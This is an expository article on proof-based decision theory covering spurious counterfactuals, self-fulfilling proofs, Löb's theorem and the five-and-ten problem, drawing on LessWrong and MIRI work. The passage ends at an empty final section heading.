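# Self-fulfilling proofs in agents that reason about their own output

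## An agent that chooses by proving theorems about itself

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among actions, given what it wants and what it knows. A proof-based agent is an idealised computer program that has access to its own source code and chooses an action by searching for formal proofs about what follows from each one. Researchers around the web forum LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley have studied such programs since about 2010, mostly using mathematical logic. Because the agent is part of the world it reasons about, it can find a proof about its own action, act on that proof, and by acting make the conclusion true. Such a proof is self-fulfilling, and it may lead the agent to choose a bad action.

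### The world and the agent

The simplest version of the set-up comes from Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), which describes two programs, world() and agent(). The first takes no input, simulates some situation and returns a number, the utility, which measures how well things went. During its run it calls agent(), which returns an integer standing for an action. Both programs are deterministic, and agent() can read the source code of both. The task is to write an agent() that makes the utility as high as possible in many different worlds, without knowing beforehand which one it will face.

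Replacing each call to agent() inside world() with the code of agent() leaves a single program without parameters, whose text already fixes its output. The agent may therefore seem to have nothing to choose. In *Controlling Constant Programs*, Vladimir Nesov (2010) responded that the output can be fixed without yet being known. He argued that the agent usually cannot infer whether a statement like "agent()=1" is true, but can make it true or false by what it returns. Making the statement true also makes its consequences true.

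A program can get hold of its own code by quining, a technique programmers named after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The text of agent() can't contain a full copy of itself, because the copy would need a copy, and so on forever. Instead, the program stores a string that holds all of its text except the string, and rebuilds its complete source by inserting the string at the right place. An English instruction can do the same: Write out the following words, then write them again in quotation marks: "Write out the following words, then write them again in quotation marks:". Anyone who follows it writes out the instruction itself. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result in the theory of computation, guarantees that any program that needs its own source can have it. Two programs can also refer to each other this way, as an agent and its universe do in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and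 Garrabrant, 2019).

### Proofs, and four words for judging them

The agent needs a formal theory to reason about the source code. The usual choice is Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard theory of the natural numbers. PA can be used to reason about programs because Gödel numbering encodes them as numbers, much as a computer stores text as bytes. Each symbol gets a code, and a string of symbols becomes one large integer. "This program returns 1" is then a statement of arithmetic. So is "this string of symbols is a valid proof of that sentence", which means that PA can express facts about its own proofs.

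A formal proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a program can check whether a proof is valid. A program can also search for proofs by going through all strings of symbols in order of length, testing whether each is a valid proof, and recording what the valid ones prove. If the search has a maximum length, it always ends.

A sentence of arithmetic is *true* if it holds of the natural numbers, and *provable* if PA has a proof of it. A theory is *consistent* if it does not prove a contradiction, and *sound* if it proves only true sentences. Every sound theory is consistent, since two contradictory sentences cannot both be true, but a consistent theory can be unsound. An example is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". Assuming PA is consistent, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that PA cannot prove its own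 consistency, so adding the axiom does not lead to a contradiction. The resulting theory is consistent but unsound, because the added axiom is false.

A statement can also be true without being provable in PA. Nearly everyone accepts that PA is consistent, for example, but PA cannot prove it. If a program halts, however, PA can prove what it returns by writing out the computation step by step, though the proof may be very long, and this includes agent().

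### What "if" means to a logician

The agent looks for theorems of the form "if I do this, I get that". The "if" is the material conditional, which is weaker than the "if" of ordinary speech because "if P then Q" means only "not P, or Q".

Suppose a café puts up a sign that reads "If you spend 20 euros, your coffee is free." A customer spends 25 euros and the café charges her for the coffee, so the sign was false. Another customer spends only 12 euros. The café hasn't broken its promise to him, whether or not it charges him for his coffee. Logicians count an "if-then" statement as true whenever the "if" part is false, whatever the "then" part is. In this sense, it is also true that if the second customer spent 20 euros, the café gave him a car.

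That last conditional is true only because he did not spend the money, so it is no guide to what would have happened if he had. When a conditional like this is about an agent's own actions and the agent can prove it, it is called a spurious counterfactual. If PA proves "not P", then one further step proves "if P then Q" for any Q.

This is why it matters that the agent uses provable conditionals rather than true ones. The agent takes only one action, and every conditional about what would follow from any other action is true, whether the outcome it gives is good or bad. A complete list of true conditionals would therefore give no guidance. A discussion under Slepnev's post made the same point with a hypothetical "mathematical intuition" that assigns high probability only to true statements about the agent's actions and still leads the agent to choose the worse action.

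### The rule, and a run on Newcomb's problem

Slepnev's rule has two steps:

1. Search all proofs up to some maximum length for theorems of the form "agent()=A implies world()=U", for any action A and any number U.
2. When the search is over, take the theorem with the largest U and return its A.

If the search finds nothing, agent() returns a default. It only reads the code and checks proofs. It never runs world(), because world() would call agent() again and start an endless loop.

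Newcomb's problem is the standard test for such rules. A predictor puts two boxes in front of someone. One holds 1,000 dollars. The other holds 1,000,000 if the predictor expects the person to take that box alone, and nothing if the predictor expects the person to take both. The prediction is reliable, and the boxes are already full or empty. In Slepnev's version, adapted here to ordinary Python, action 1 means taking the single box and action 2 means taking both:

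```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The predictor here is a call to agent(). If agent()=1, the second line puts 1,000,000 in the box, the third adds nothing, and world() returns 1,000,000. If agent()=2, the box stays empty, the third line adds 1,000, and world() returns 1,000. Both theorems have short proofs that use only the code of world(), not that of agent(). Action 1 yields the larger number, so agent() returns 1 and world() returns 1,000,000.

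One of the two theorems, "agent()=2 implies world()=1,000", is true only because the agent never returns 2, so its "if" part is false, as in the conditional about the car. Slepnev called the reason why the rule works "very weird". Let U be the largest number that the search finds, and A the action that goes with it. The agent returns A, which makes the "if" part of "agent()=A implies world()=U" true. PA is sound, so the theorem is also true, and world() therefore returns U. In Newcomb's problem, U is at least 1,000,000, because the search easily finds the theorem with that number, and world() cannot return more. The agent must therefore have returned 1.

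The same reasoning rules out theorems with absurd payoffs. Suppose the search found "agent()=2 implies world()=5,000,000". The agent would return 2, world() would return 1,000, and PA would have proved something false. The search also cannot find a proof that agent() does *not* return 2, provided the length limit leaves room for a step or two more, because those steps would yield the five-million theorem. The agent therefore cannot know its own choice during the search, and each action it considers looks like a coherent possibility, although only one is.

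Commenters on Slepnev's post asked why an agent that can prove theorems couldn't follow this argument itself, conclude that it will return 1, and get into trouble from there. They found that the argument assumes PA is at least consistent, which PA cannot prove. People reasoning about the agent from outside can make that assumption, but the agent can't, because it works inside PA. It can only prove what it will return by tracing its own run line by line, and that proof is longer than any it searches.

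As another commenter pointed out, the guarantee covers only the theorem on which the agent acts. Suppose the search finds "agent()=1 implies world()=5" and "agent()=2 implies world()=1,000". The agent will certainly return 2 and get 1,000, but it does not follow that action 1 would have brought 5.

### Why let it read its own code

One of Slepnev's readers proposed a shortcut, replacing agent() in the code of world() with the constant 1, running the result, doing the same with 2, and picking whichever constant gives the better result. This works for the program above, as Slepnev conceded.

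The shortcut stops working when the predictor is not a literal call to agent(). In Nesov's variant of the problem, the box is filled according to a different program, agent2(), which returns the same value as agent() but may otherwise be different. The shortcut replaces only the visible call to agent(). Choosing 2 adds 1,000 to the total whatever agent2() returns, so an agent using the shortcut takes both boxes. Since agent2() also returns 2, the large box is empty and the agent gets only 1,000. A proof-based agent that can prove agent2()=agent() derives the same two theorems as before and gets the million.

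The Prisoner's Dilemma between identical programs has the same structure. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, compare two ways of handling it. Causal decision theory, the standard academic account, evaluates an action by what it physically causes, so it treats the other player's cooperation as having a fixed probability *p*. Cooperating is then worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1, so defecting is better whatever *p* is. But identical deterministic programs cannot return different answers. An agent that proves theorems from the code finds that it gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates.

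They also point out that the agent does not need a separate procedure for locating itself in the world. Copies and predictors may be written in another language or scrambled beyond recognition, but if a proof connects them to the agent's output, a search through all proofs will find it. However, nobody could run such a search on anything of interest. Soares and Fallenstein offer their version, which has no length limit and needs an impossible device to carry it out, as a definition of a good choice. Slepnev's version would run on an ordinary computer in principle, though he too called it completely impractical. His version also assumes a fair world(), one whose result depends only on what agent() returns. A world() that inspected the agent's source code and gave particular programs bad results could make any agent fail.

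### Where the idea came from

Slepnev claimed credit only for the formalisation. The older idea is Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2009) condensed it into the advice to choose as though controlling the output of the computation one implements, wherever that computation runs. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) described an agent that knows its own source code and weighs the logical consequences of returning one output or another, but he left an unspecified "mathematical intuition subroutine" to work out those consequences. His proposal later became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). Nesov contributed the view that the agent has to infer where in the world its decision makes a difference. Slepnev replaced Dai's unspecified subroutine with proof search, which gave what the later literature calls proof-based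 UDT.

### Knowing the answer too early

The method relies on the agent not having proved what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein show what can otherwise go wrong by applying the proof search to a different program, whose entire code is "return Low". Its possible actions are High, Med and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1. PA easily proves that this program does not return Med. PA can therefore prove that "the program returns Med" implies anything, including an outcome of 3, so a search that considers Med before High reports Med as the best action.

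That mistake does no harm to a program that was always going to return Low. Slepnev's agent has some protection, because if it proved an action impossible, that action would look better than all the others and the agent would take it. But this protection depends on his rule, which waits until the search is over and then takes the action with the largest number it has found. An equally natural rule would have an agent act on the first proof it finds that compares its two options. What does such an agent do if that proof is about its own future action?

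## How a good and a bad prediction can both be consistent

Such an agent may take the worse option without making a mistake in its reasoning. In *Decision Theories*, Patrick LaVictoire (2012), who posted on LessWrong as orthonormal, showed how this can happen in a game that anyone would find easy. LaVictoire imagined a tournament in which programmers submit programs to play games against one another. Each program can read its own source code, its opponent's and the game's. The programs keep no memories between rounds, and each programmer wants to win as much prize money as possible.

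One candidate for the tournament is a program that LaVictoire called naive decision theory. For each output it could give, it tries to prove a statement of the form "if my output is x, then my payoff is u". If it finds a proof for every output, it gives the output with the largest u. Otherwise, it falls back on a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. This fallback seems to make the program safe by limiting the worst outcome to an ordinary equilibrium. Naive decision theory needs only one theorem for each output, an important difference from Slepnev's agent, which collects every theorem up to a length limit and then takes the largest number.

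### The game with 1 and 10 dollars

The game has a single player, the program X. If X outputs a, it gets 1 dollar. If it outputs b, it gets 10. LaVictoire wrote out two chains of proofs that could lead to a decision:

| Step | Chain ending in b | Chain ending in a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prove "if the output is a, the payoff is 1" | Prove "the output is a" |
| 2 | Prove "if the output is b, the payoff is 10" | Prove "if the output is a, the payoff is 1" |
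| 3 | Output b | Prove "if the output is b, the payoff is 0" |
| 4 | | Output a |

The programmer wants the chain that ends in b. In the other chain, X compares 1 with 0, outputs a and misses out on 10 dollars. LaVictoire claims that a bad self-fulfilling prophecy is "just as consistent as a good one".

Every line of the bad chain is true. "The output is a" is true because X goes on to output a. "If the output is a, the payoff is 1" is true by the rules of the game, whatever X does. "If the output is b, the payoff is 0" is also true, even though the game pays 10 dollars for b, because it is a material conditional. It means only "the output is not b, or the payoff is 0", and the output is not b.

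X can also prove that last line. It has already proved that its output is a, and it gives only one output, so "the output is not b" follows. X can then prove that b implies any payoff, whether 0, minus 1,000 or a million. If it had found the proof for a million first, it would have output b, so the order of the search matters. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, explains how X can prove "the output is a" before it has given any output.

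The bad chain can arise even if X's axioms are consistent. One of LaVictoire's readers doubted this. LaVictoire instructs X to *assume* that its output is b and then work out the payoff. The reader argued that "the output is a" contradicts this assumption, so a prover working from consistent axioms should avoid it. But in ordinary logic, assuming P and deducing Q is equivalent to proving "if P then Q". A contradiction that follows from an assumption shows that the assumption is false, as in any proof by contradiction, not that the axioms are inconsistent. X can derive any payoff from a false assumption of this kind.

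### What makes a conditional spurious

A conditional can have a false "if" part without being spurious. For example, when X follows the good chain and outputs b, the "if" part of "if the output is a, the payoff is 1" is false. The conditional is still a good guide, because its proof relies on the game's rule of paying 1 dollar to anything that outputs a.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, separates the two cases by asking why the conditional is true. He says a spurious counterfactual is true by accident, or at least in a way that is irrelevant to the decision, because its truth does not come from any relationship between the universe and agents that take the action.

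The same action can have both a spurious conditional and one that is not spurious. When X outputs a, the rules of the game still allow a proof of "if the output is b, the payoff is 10", which is not spurious. The spurious conditional "if the output is b, the payoff is 0" is also a theorem. The two do not contradict each other, because their shared "if" part is false. Together they imply that the output is not b, which is true.

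### Why experience does not correct the agent

LaVictoire pointed out that X cannot prove a spurious counterfactual about the output it actually gives. Because the "if" part is true, a sound theory can prove only the payoff that X gets. The same reasoning ruled out absurd payoffs for Slepnev's agent, and Benson-Tilsen relies on it in his proofs.

The misleading conditionals are therefore all about outcomes that X never observes. X proves that a pays 1 dollar, outputs a, and gets 1 dollar. If it played a thousand rounds and remembered them, it would have a thousand correct predictions and no sign that anything was wrong.

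X resembles someone who never eats at a restaurant because they think it is terrible, except that the diner's belief could be false, and a friend who has eaten there could correct it. X has no false belief to correct. Even a proof from the rules that b implies a payoff of 10 would not refute the theorem that b implies a payoff of 0, because both are true. Demski and Garrabrant argue more generally that, depending on how an agent handles counterfactuals, a spurious one may remove the feedback that would have corrected it. In the proof-based case, the spurious counterfactual may even help make itself true, because it leads the agent to avoid the action.

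### Consistency, truth and correct predictions

Testing the agent's reasoning for consistency does not screen out the bad chain, because both chains are consistent. Statements are consistent if there is a situation in which all of them are true. The statements in the bad chain are all true if X outputs a and gets 1 dollar, and those in the good chain are all true if X outputs b and gets 10 dollars. A contradiction appears only if someone combines the prediction "the output is a" with the output b.

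Consistency rules out some errors. If X outputs a and halts, its run is finite, so PA proves both that the output is a and that the payoff is 1. A proof of "if the output is a, the payoff is 7" would then make PA inconsistent. But this argument rules out errors only in the conditional about a, and the harmful conditional is about b.

Even requiring every statement the agent uses to be true would not rule out the bad chain, since the line-by-line check showed that all its statements are true. Slepnev, posting as cousin_it, likewise concluded in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) that it is not enough for a proof searcher to return only valid arguments, because valid arguments can make an agent choose arbitrary actions. In his example, a valid proof leads an agent to take 5 when it could have had 10.

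The problem also affects agents that don't insist on proof. Two years earlier, a commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* had imagined an agent with a function, probability(), that returns how likely a logical statement is to be true. The commenter was probably Benja Fallenstein, Soares's co-author, whom Slepnev credits with first pointing out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT. For every action A and every possible payoff U, the agent computes the probability that "agent()=A implies world()=U". It uses these probabilities to calculate each action's expected payoff, and takes the action with the highest.

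How could anyone tell a good probability() from a bad one? The commenter had once thought that it might work to score each candidate by how much probability it gives to false statements, with a lower total being better. This world shows why that fails:

```
def world():
    return 1000 if agent() == 1 else 5
```

Suppose an "evil" function gives 99% probability to "agent()=1 implies world()=1" and 99% to "agent()=2 implies world()=5". If it puts the remaining 1% on small payoffs, action 1 seems to be worth about 1 and action 2 about 5. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, when it could have had 1,000. Both statements are then true, the first because the agent did not return 1, so the score does not penalise the function for either of them. (The 1% does need to go on small payoffs. If the function put it on 1,000 for action 1 alone, the expected payoff of that action would rise to almost 11,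 and the agent would take it.)

Changing the score to also penalise low probabilities for true statements would not solve the problem. It would penalise the evil function for giving a low probability to the true statement "agent()=1 implies world()=1,000". But a function with a perfect score would then have to give 100% to every conditional about action 1, which would not help the agent choose an action.

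A reply to the comment suggested that the distinction between true and provable statements might be central to decision theory. The original commenter doubted that anyone could build a world in which Slepnev's proof-searching agent clearly chose badly, except by making the proofs too long to find. That may well be right for Slepnev's rule, but LaVictoire's game shows that some proof-searching agents can still choose badly, because each line of the bad chain is provable as well as true.

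The designer could also check whether the agent does what it predicted, but a bad prediction can pass this check as easily as a good one. X proves "the output is a" and then outputs a, so its prediction is correct. A correct rain forecast is some evidence that the forecaster is good at the job, because the forecast did not cause the rain, whereas X's prediction comes true because X acts on it. An agent that acted on a proof of "the output is b" would have been just as accurate and would have received 9 dollars more.

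A commenter on LaVictoire's post saw the same pattern in Newcomb's problem. A follower of causal decision theory who knows that the predictor knows which theory he follows can prove that the large box is empty. His choice is then between 1,000 dollars and nothing, so he takes both boxes, as the predictor expected. The commenter wrote, "Nothing inconsistent there, just tragic." Some defenders of causal decision theory would deny that he chose badly, since the box was already empty when he chose. X seems hard to defend in this way, because the game would have paid it 10 dollars for the other output.

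### Two programs with one description

The two chains belong to two different programs, though LaVictoire's claim is easy to misread as saying that one program could produce either output. X is deterministic and uses no random numbers in this game, so it has only one possible output. Both programs fit the description of naive decision theory, but they search for proofs differently. LaVictoire noted that the order in which X looks for proofs is part of the definition of X, and Benson-Tilsen later proved, for one class of agents, that changing only the search order can change the action.

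Neither program could have followed the other's chain. The program that outputs b, for example, cannot prove "the output is a" unless PA is inconsistent, because the statement is false for that program and PA can refute it by tracing the run. The claim that the bad prediction is as consistent as the good one therefore compares two different programs, each with its own prediction.

One reader concluded from this that naive decision theory is underspecified rather than faulty, since the description does not settle what the program will output. This seems fair, but the programmer still wants a description that rules out the program that outputs a. LaVictoire also worried that the underspecification might be a security hole. If X's source code became public before the tournament, a rival might be able to write a program that leads X to prove spurious counterfactuals about every output except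 the one that suits the rival.

### What the other action would have brought

Outputting a is a mistake because X would have got 10 dollars if it had output b. Judging a choice as good or bad means comparing what the agent got with what it would have got by acting differently. Consistency, truth and accurate prediction don't involve this comparison, and a material conditional cannot supply it.

Physics has many examples of a stronger "if". One commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* mentioned the ideal gas law, which implies that doubling the absolute temperature of a gas at constant volume would double its pressure. This is true and informative even for a gas that nobody ever heats.

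The payment rule in LaVictoire's game corresponds to the gas law. The payoff depends only on the output, so any program that outputs b gets 10 dollars. Benson-Tilsen notes that in a universe like this an agent could search for proofs about the policies it might follow instead of proofs about itself, treating each policy as a separate program. A policy of outputting b does output b, so the "if" part of the conditional is true, and a sound theory can prove only the correct payoff. He set this approach aside because he wanted to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction. Such an agent draws conclusions from assumptions about its *own* output.

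Copies also cause trouble for the physical "if". In another comment on Slepnev's post, Fallenstein described a way to define what would happen if an agent acted differently. The procedure starts from the state of the world just after the agent has decided, replaces the agent with a version that chose another action, and lets the laws of physics run from there. This gives a definite answer for every action. But in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical copies, the procedure replaces only one copy, so both defect, as they would under causal decision theory.

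Fallenstein concluded that the agent should instead ask what would happen if its *program* returned a different result, which would change the output of both copies at once. But what a program returns is a mathematical fact, so asking what would follow if it returned something else is like asking what would follow if 7 were not a prime number. Demski and Garrabrant call such conditionals counterlogicals, because their "if" part is logically impossible, not merely false. Another commenter preferred to keep the physical "if" for everyday decisions and use the logical one only as a supplement, since people usually have no access to their own source code and don't contradict themselves by considering two options.

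Fallenstein admitted that it is not obvious what a counterlogical means, or whether it can mean anything coherent, but thought that Slepnev had given an answer. On this answer, an action would lead to whatever the agent can prove follows from it. In LaVictoire's game, an agent that outputs a can prove that b implies a payoff of 0, although b would have earned it 10 dollars.

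## How the bad prediction gets proved: Löb's theorem

LaVictoire's bad chain starts with a proof of "the output is a", which the program finds before it has output anything. Nothing in the game favours a, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 explains how such a proof can arise. The theorem also shows that some agents are bound to follow the bad chain if they search for long enough.

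### Henkin's question

In 1931, Kurt Gödel constructed a sentence of arithmetic that is equivalent to the claim that it is itself unprovable. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove this sentence, so the sentence is true. In 1952, Leon Henkin asked whether a theory like PA proves or leaves undecided a sentence that is equivalent to the claim that it is itself *provable*. Logicians now call this a Henkin sentence.

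A comparison with the truth-teller, "This sentence is true", suggests that there may be no answer. The truth-teller can consistently be either true or false, and nothing else settles which it is. A Henkin sentence seems to be in the same position. If PA proves it, then it is provable, as it claims, and so it is true. If PA does not prove it, then it is false, and a sound theory should not prove a false sentence.

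Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula expresses "provable". According to Halbach and Visser's *The Henkin Sentence* (2014), Kreisel accepted any formula that PA can prove of exactly the provable sentences. Henkin suggested simple examples of such formulas. Let q be the number of the Henkin sentence. If "provable" means "provable, or equal to sentence q", PA proves the Henkin sentence trivially. If it means "provable, and not equal to sentence q", PA refutes it. But Henkin did not accept these formulas as a fair reading of his question. He objected that "provable, or equal to sentence q" is a different claim from "provable", even if it holds of the same sentences. Kreisel had not settled the question for the standard formula.

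*Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (Löb, 1955) answered the question for the standard formula. It showed that PA proves every Henkin sentence if the formula for "provable" meets a few basic conditions.

The resemblance to the truth-teller is misleading. PA cannot define truth for all its own sentences, but it can for a limited class of them, so logicians can build a restricted truth-teller in arithmetic. Halbach and Visser note that PA may prove this sentence, refute it or do neither, depending on details such as how the sentence is coded as a number. Löb's answer to Henkin does not depend on such details.

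### The theorem and its proof

Löb proved something more general than Henkin had asked for. Write □P for the arithmetical statement that P is provable in PA. Löb's theorem then reads:

**If PA proves "□P implies P", then PA proves P.**

For a Henkin sentence, "□P implies P" is one half of the equivalence that defines it, so PA proves the sentence.

The theorem is surprising because PA is sound, so every sentence of the form "□P implies P" is true, and one might expect PA to prove them all. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture, as an example. One can accept that the hypothesis is true if PA proves it, without taking a view on the hypothesis itself. But by Löb's theorem, PA can prove this conditional only if it can prove the Riemann hypothesis.

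Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Let P be "0=1". Since P is false, "□P implies P" is equivalent to "PA does not prove 0=1", which means that PA is consistent. PA can therefore prove its own consistency only if it can also prove 0=1.

The proof needs three facts about □, known as the derivability conditions. Following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, they are:

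- **D1.** If PA proves P, then PA proves □P. Checking a proof is a finite computation, and PA can carry it out.
- **D2.** PA proves "if □(P implies Q), then □P implies □Q". A proof of "P implies Q" and a proof of P can always be joined into a proof of Q, and PA can prove this.
- **D3.** PA proves "□P implies □□P". This is D1 again, except that PA itself now proves that it holds.

The proof also needs Gödel's diagonal lemma, which lets a sentence refer to itself, much as quining lets a program refer to its own source code. For any property that PA can express, there is a sentence that PA proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. Here the lemma gives a sentence B that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then P".

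Now assume that PA proves "□P implies P". PA then proves each of these lines:

1. B is equivalent to "□B implies P". This is the diagonal lemma.
2. □B implies □(□B implies P). By D1, PA proves that line 1 is provable, and D2 then turns a proof of B into a proof of "□B implies P".
3. □B implies (□□B implies □P). This applies D2 to the end of line 2.
4. □B implies □□B. This is D3.
5. □B implies □P, from lines 3 and 4.
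6. □B implies P, from line 5 and the assumption that □P implies P.
7. B, because line 6 is exactly what B is equivalent to.
8. □B, by D1 from line 7.
9. P, from lines 6 and 8.

The proof uses the assumption only at line 6. No other line depends on what P is about or on whether there is independent reason to believe it.

Löb pointed out that the same method gives a paradox in ordinary language. Let A be any sentence, such as "pigs can fly", and let B be "If this sentence is true, then so is A." Suppose B is true. Then its "if" part holds, so A is true. This shows that if B is true, then A is true. That conditional is B itself, so B is true, and therefore A is true. The argument works for every A because "if A is true, then A" holds for every sentence. The paradox doesn't arise in PA because line 6 needs "if P is *provable*, then P", which PA cannot prove for most sentences.

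In ordinary mathematics, Löb's theorem mostly shows what PA cannot prove. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not make the hypothesis true, so there is no easy way to get from "it is provable" to "it is true" inside PA. But suppose P is "this agent takes 5 dollars", and the agent's code makes it take 5 dollars if it finds a proof that it will. PA can prove "□P implies P" from that part of the code alone, so by Löb's theorem it also proves P.

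This is why the theorem appears often in the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New report* (2015) quotes LaVictoire's explanation that the theorem illustrates the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm considers its own output as part of the universe.

### The five-and-ten problem

The usual example is the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent A() and a universe U() that work roughly like this:

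```
A():
    spend some time searching for proofs of
        "(A()=5 implies U()=x) and (A()=10 implies U()=y)"
        with x and y taken from 0, 5, 10
    if the search finds a proof with x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10

U():
    if A() = 10: return 10
    if A() = 5: return 5
```

The agent takes the 10 unless it can prove that the 5 is better. Demski and Garrabrant show that if the agent searches long enough for a proof, it always takes the 5, even though the 5 is not better.

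The reason is easiest to see if the search has no limit. We therefore give the agent a provability oracle, an idealised device that instantly determines whether a statement is provable in PA. The agent asks the oracle about the three pairs of payoffs in which x is larger than y: 5 and 0, 10 and 0, and 10 and 5. If the oracle answers yes for any of them, the agent takes the 5.

This whole procedure reduces to one line, which PA can prove: *the agent takes 5 if and only if it is provable that the agent takes 5.*

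Suppose PA proves that the agent takes 5. PA can also prove from the code of U() that taking 5 brings 5. Since the agent takes only one bill, PA proves that it does not take 10, and therefore that "if the agent takes 10, it gets 0". The oracle then returns yes for the pair 5 and 0, so the agent takes 5.

For the other direction, suppose the agent takes 5. The oracle must have returned yes for one of the three pairs, so PA proves that taking 10 yields either 0 or 5. But PA also proves from the code of U() that taking 10 yields 10. Both conditionals can hold only if the agent does not take 10, so PA proves that it does not. The only other action the code of A() allows is taking 5, so PA proves that the agent takes 5.

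The equivalence also holds for the two pairs with a payoff of 10 for taking 5. A proof of either would show that the agent takes neither 5 nor 10, which is a contradiction, so these pairs are provable only if PA is inconsistent. In that case PA proves everything, including "the agent takes 5", and the oracle returns yes to every question, so the agent does take 5.

The equivalence has to hold even if PA is inconsistent, because PA cannot rule out its own inconsistency. If it failed in that case, PA could not prove the equivalence, and Löb's theorem would not apply.

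As it is, "the agent takes 5" is a Henkin sentence. By Löb's theorem PA proves it, and the agent takes the 5.

The proof uses the sentence B, which here amounts to "if this sentence is provable, the agent takes 5", and the fact that the agent would act on a proof that it takes 5. Because the proof does not trace the agent's run, a program can find such a proof about its own output before it has given any. Once PA proves that the agent takes 5, proving the bad prediction about the other bill takes only a few more steps.

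Demski and Garrabrant get the same result by applying Löb's theorem to the whole pair of conditionals, "taking 5 brings 5, and taking 10 brings 0", instead of to "the agent takes 5". The LessWrong post *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* also reduces the pair to "if I can prove I will take 5, then I will take 5". It compares this rule to that of a person who means to drink coffee but would do something terrible if they found a proof that they will do it. The proof gives no reason to do the terrible thing, but a person who followed this rule would do it.

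### Why the argument does not give 10 as well

In a comment on abramdemski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), an earlier version of the same material on LessWrong, Eigil Rischel asked why Löb's theorem can't also make the agent take 10 if it can make the agent take 5. If both arguments worked, PA would be inconsistent.

The argument for 10 would need PA to prove "if it is provable that the agent takes 10, then the agent takes 10". But the agent takes 10 only if the oracle answers no for all three pairs, and to prove that, PA would have to prove that some sentences are unprovable. PA would then have proved its own consistency, since an inconsistent theory proves every sentence. Rischel came to the same explanation after a reply from another commenter. Taking the 5 requires only that a proof exists, but taking the 10 requires that no proof exists, which is much harder for PA to prove.

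The agent in LaVictoire's game could turn out either way because the description of naive decision theory didn't specify the search order. Here, with an oracle, every program that fits the description takes the 5, whatever order it asks its questions in.

Ian Televan, another commenter, pointed out that the agent's code does not try to get the most money, so it is not strange that it takes 5. Demski agreed about the code, but said that someone who had never heard of spurious proofs might easily write such an agent, and that researchers had once seriously proposed something like it. That is a fair defence of the example, though it means that the example shows a danger in one kind of design, not in all proof-based agents.

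The design also favours the 5 regardless of the money, because the agent takes the 5 if it finds a proof and takes the 10 only by default. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by designing it this way. Löb's theorem would make the agent take the 10 if the two actions were swapped in the code.

### An agent that compares what it has found

Benson-Tilsen derived the bad choice from Löb's theorem in 2014, before Demski and Garrabrant did, for an agent that does not treat either action as a default. For each action, this agent stores the first theorem it finds of the form "if I take this action, I get u". Once it has a theorem for each action, it takes the action with the larger u. This procedure is close to LaVictoire's naive decision theory.

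The universe again pays 5 for taking 5 and 10 for taking 10. In words, the derivation has nine lines, all of which PA is supposed to prove:

| Line | What PA proves |
|---|---|
| 1 | If the agent takes 5, it gets 5 |
| 2 | Line 1 is provable |
| 3 ★ | The agent finds the proof of line 1 |
| 4 | If it is provable that the agent takes 5, then it is provable that the agent takes 5 |
| 5 | If it is provable that the agent takes 5, then it is provable that it does not take 10 |
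| 6 | If it is provable that the agent takes 5, then it is provable that taking 10 brings 0 |
| 7 ★ | If it is provable that the agent takes 5, then the agent finds the proof that taking 10 brings 0 |
| 8 | If it is provable that the agent takes 5, then the agent takes 5 |
| 9 | The agent takes 5 |

Line 4 is trivial and only sets up the lines after it. Line 8 follows because the agent has stored a value of 5 for taking 5 and a value of 0 for taking 10. Line 9 is Löb's theorem.

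The stars mark two steps that Benson-Tilsen singles out because PA cannot always make them. Both go from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds that proof". The universe's code also gives a proof that taking 10 brings 10. If the agent finds that proof first, it stores 10 as the payoff, ignores any later theorem about the same action, and takes the 10. To get line 7, PA must therefore prove that if "taking 10 brings 0" has a proof, the agent finds it before a proof of any other payoff for taking 10. PA can prove this only with a good deal of information about the order in which the agent searches.

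Benson-Tilsen's formal model gives the agent what he calls a halting oracle, so it no longer has to search for proofs. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order, checks with the oracle whether "this action brings u" is provable, and stores the first u that passes. Suppose it checks 5 first for taking 5, and 0 first for taking 10. Line 3 now holds, because the first check for taking 5 succeeds. Line 7 also holds, because if "the agent takes 5" is provable, so is "taking 10 brings 0", which is the first statement the agent checks for taking 10. This agent takes the 5.

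The same derivation fails for 10. Suppose it is provable that this agent takes 10. The agent has stored a 5 for taking 5, so it will take the 10 only if it stores a 10 for that action. But it first checks whether "taking 10 brings 0" is provable. If PA is consistent, no such proof exists, because together with the universe's code it would show that the agent does not take 10, contradicting the proof that it does. The agent would move on, eventually store a 10, and take the 10. However, this argument assumes that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove, so PA cannot prove that the agent finds the theorem "taking 10 brings 10".

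More generally, the starred steps cannot hold for both actions of the same agent unless PA is inconsistent. If they did, PA would prove both "the agent takes 5" and "the agent takes 10", but it also proves that the agent takes only one of them. For his class of agents, Benson-Tilsen proves which action each search order leads to.

### Provable is not the same as found

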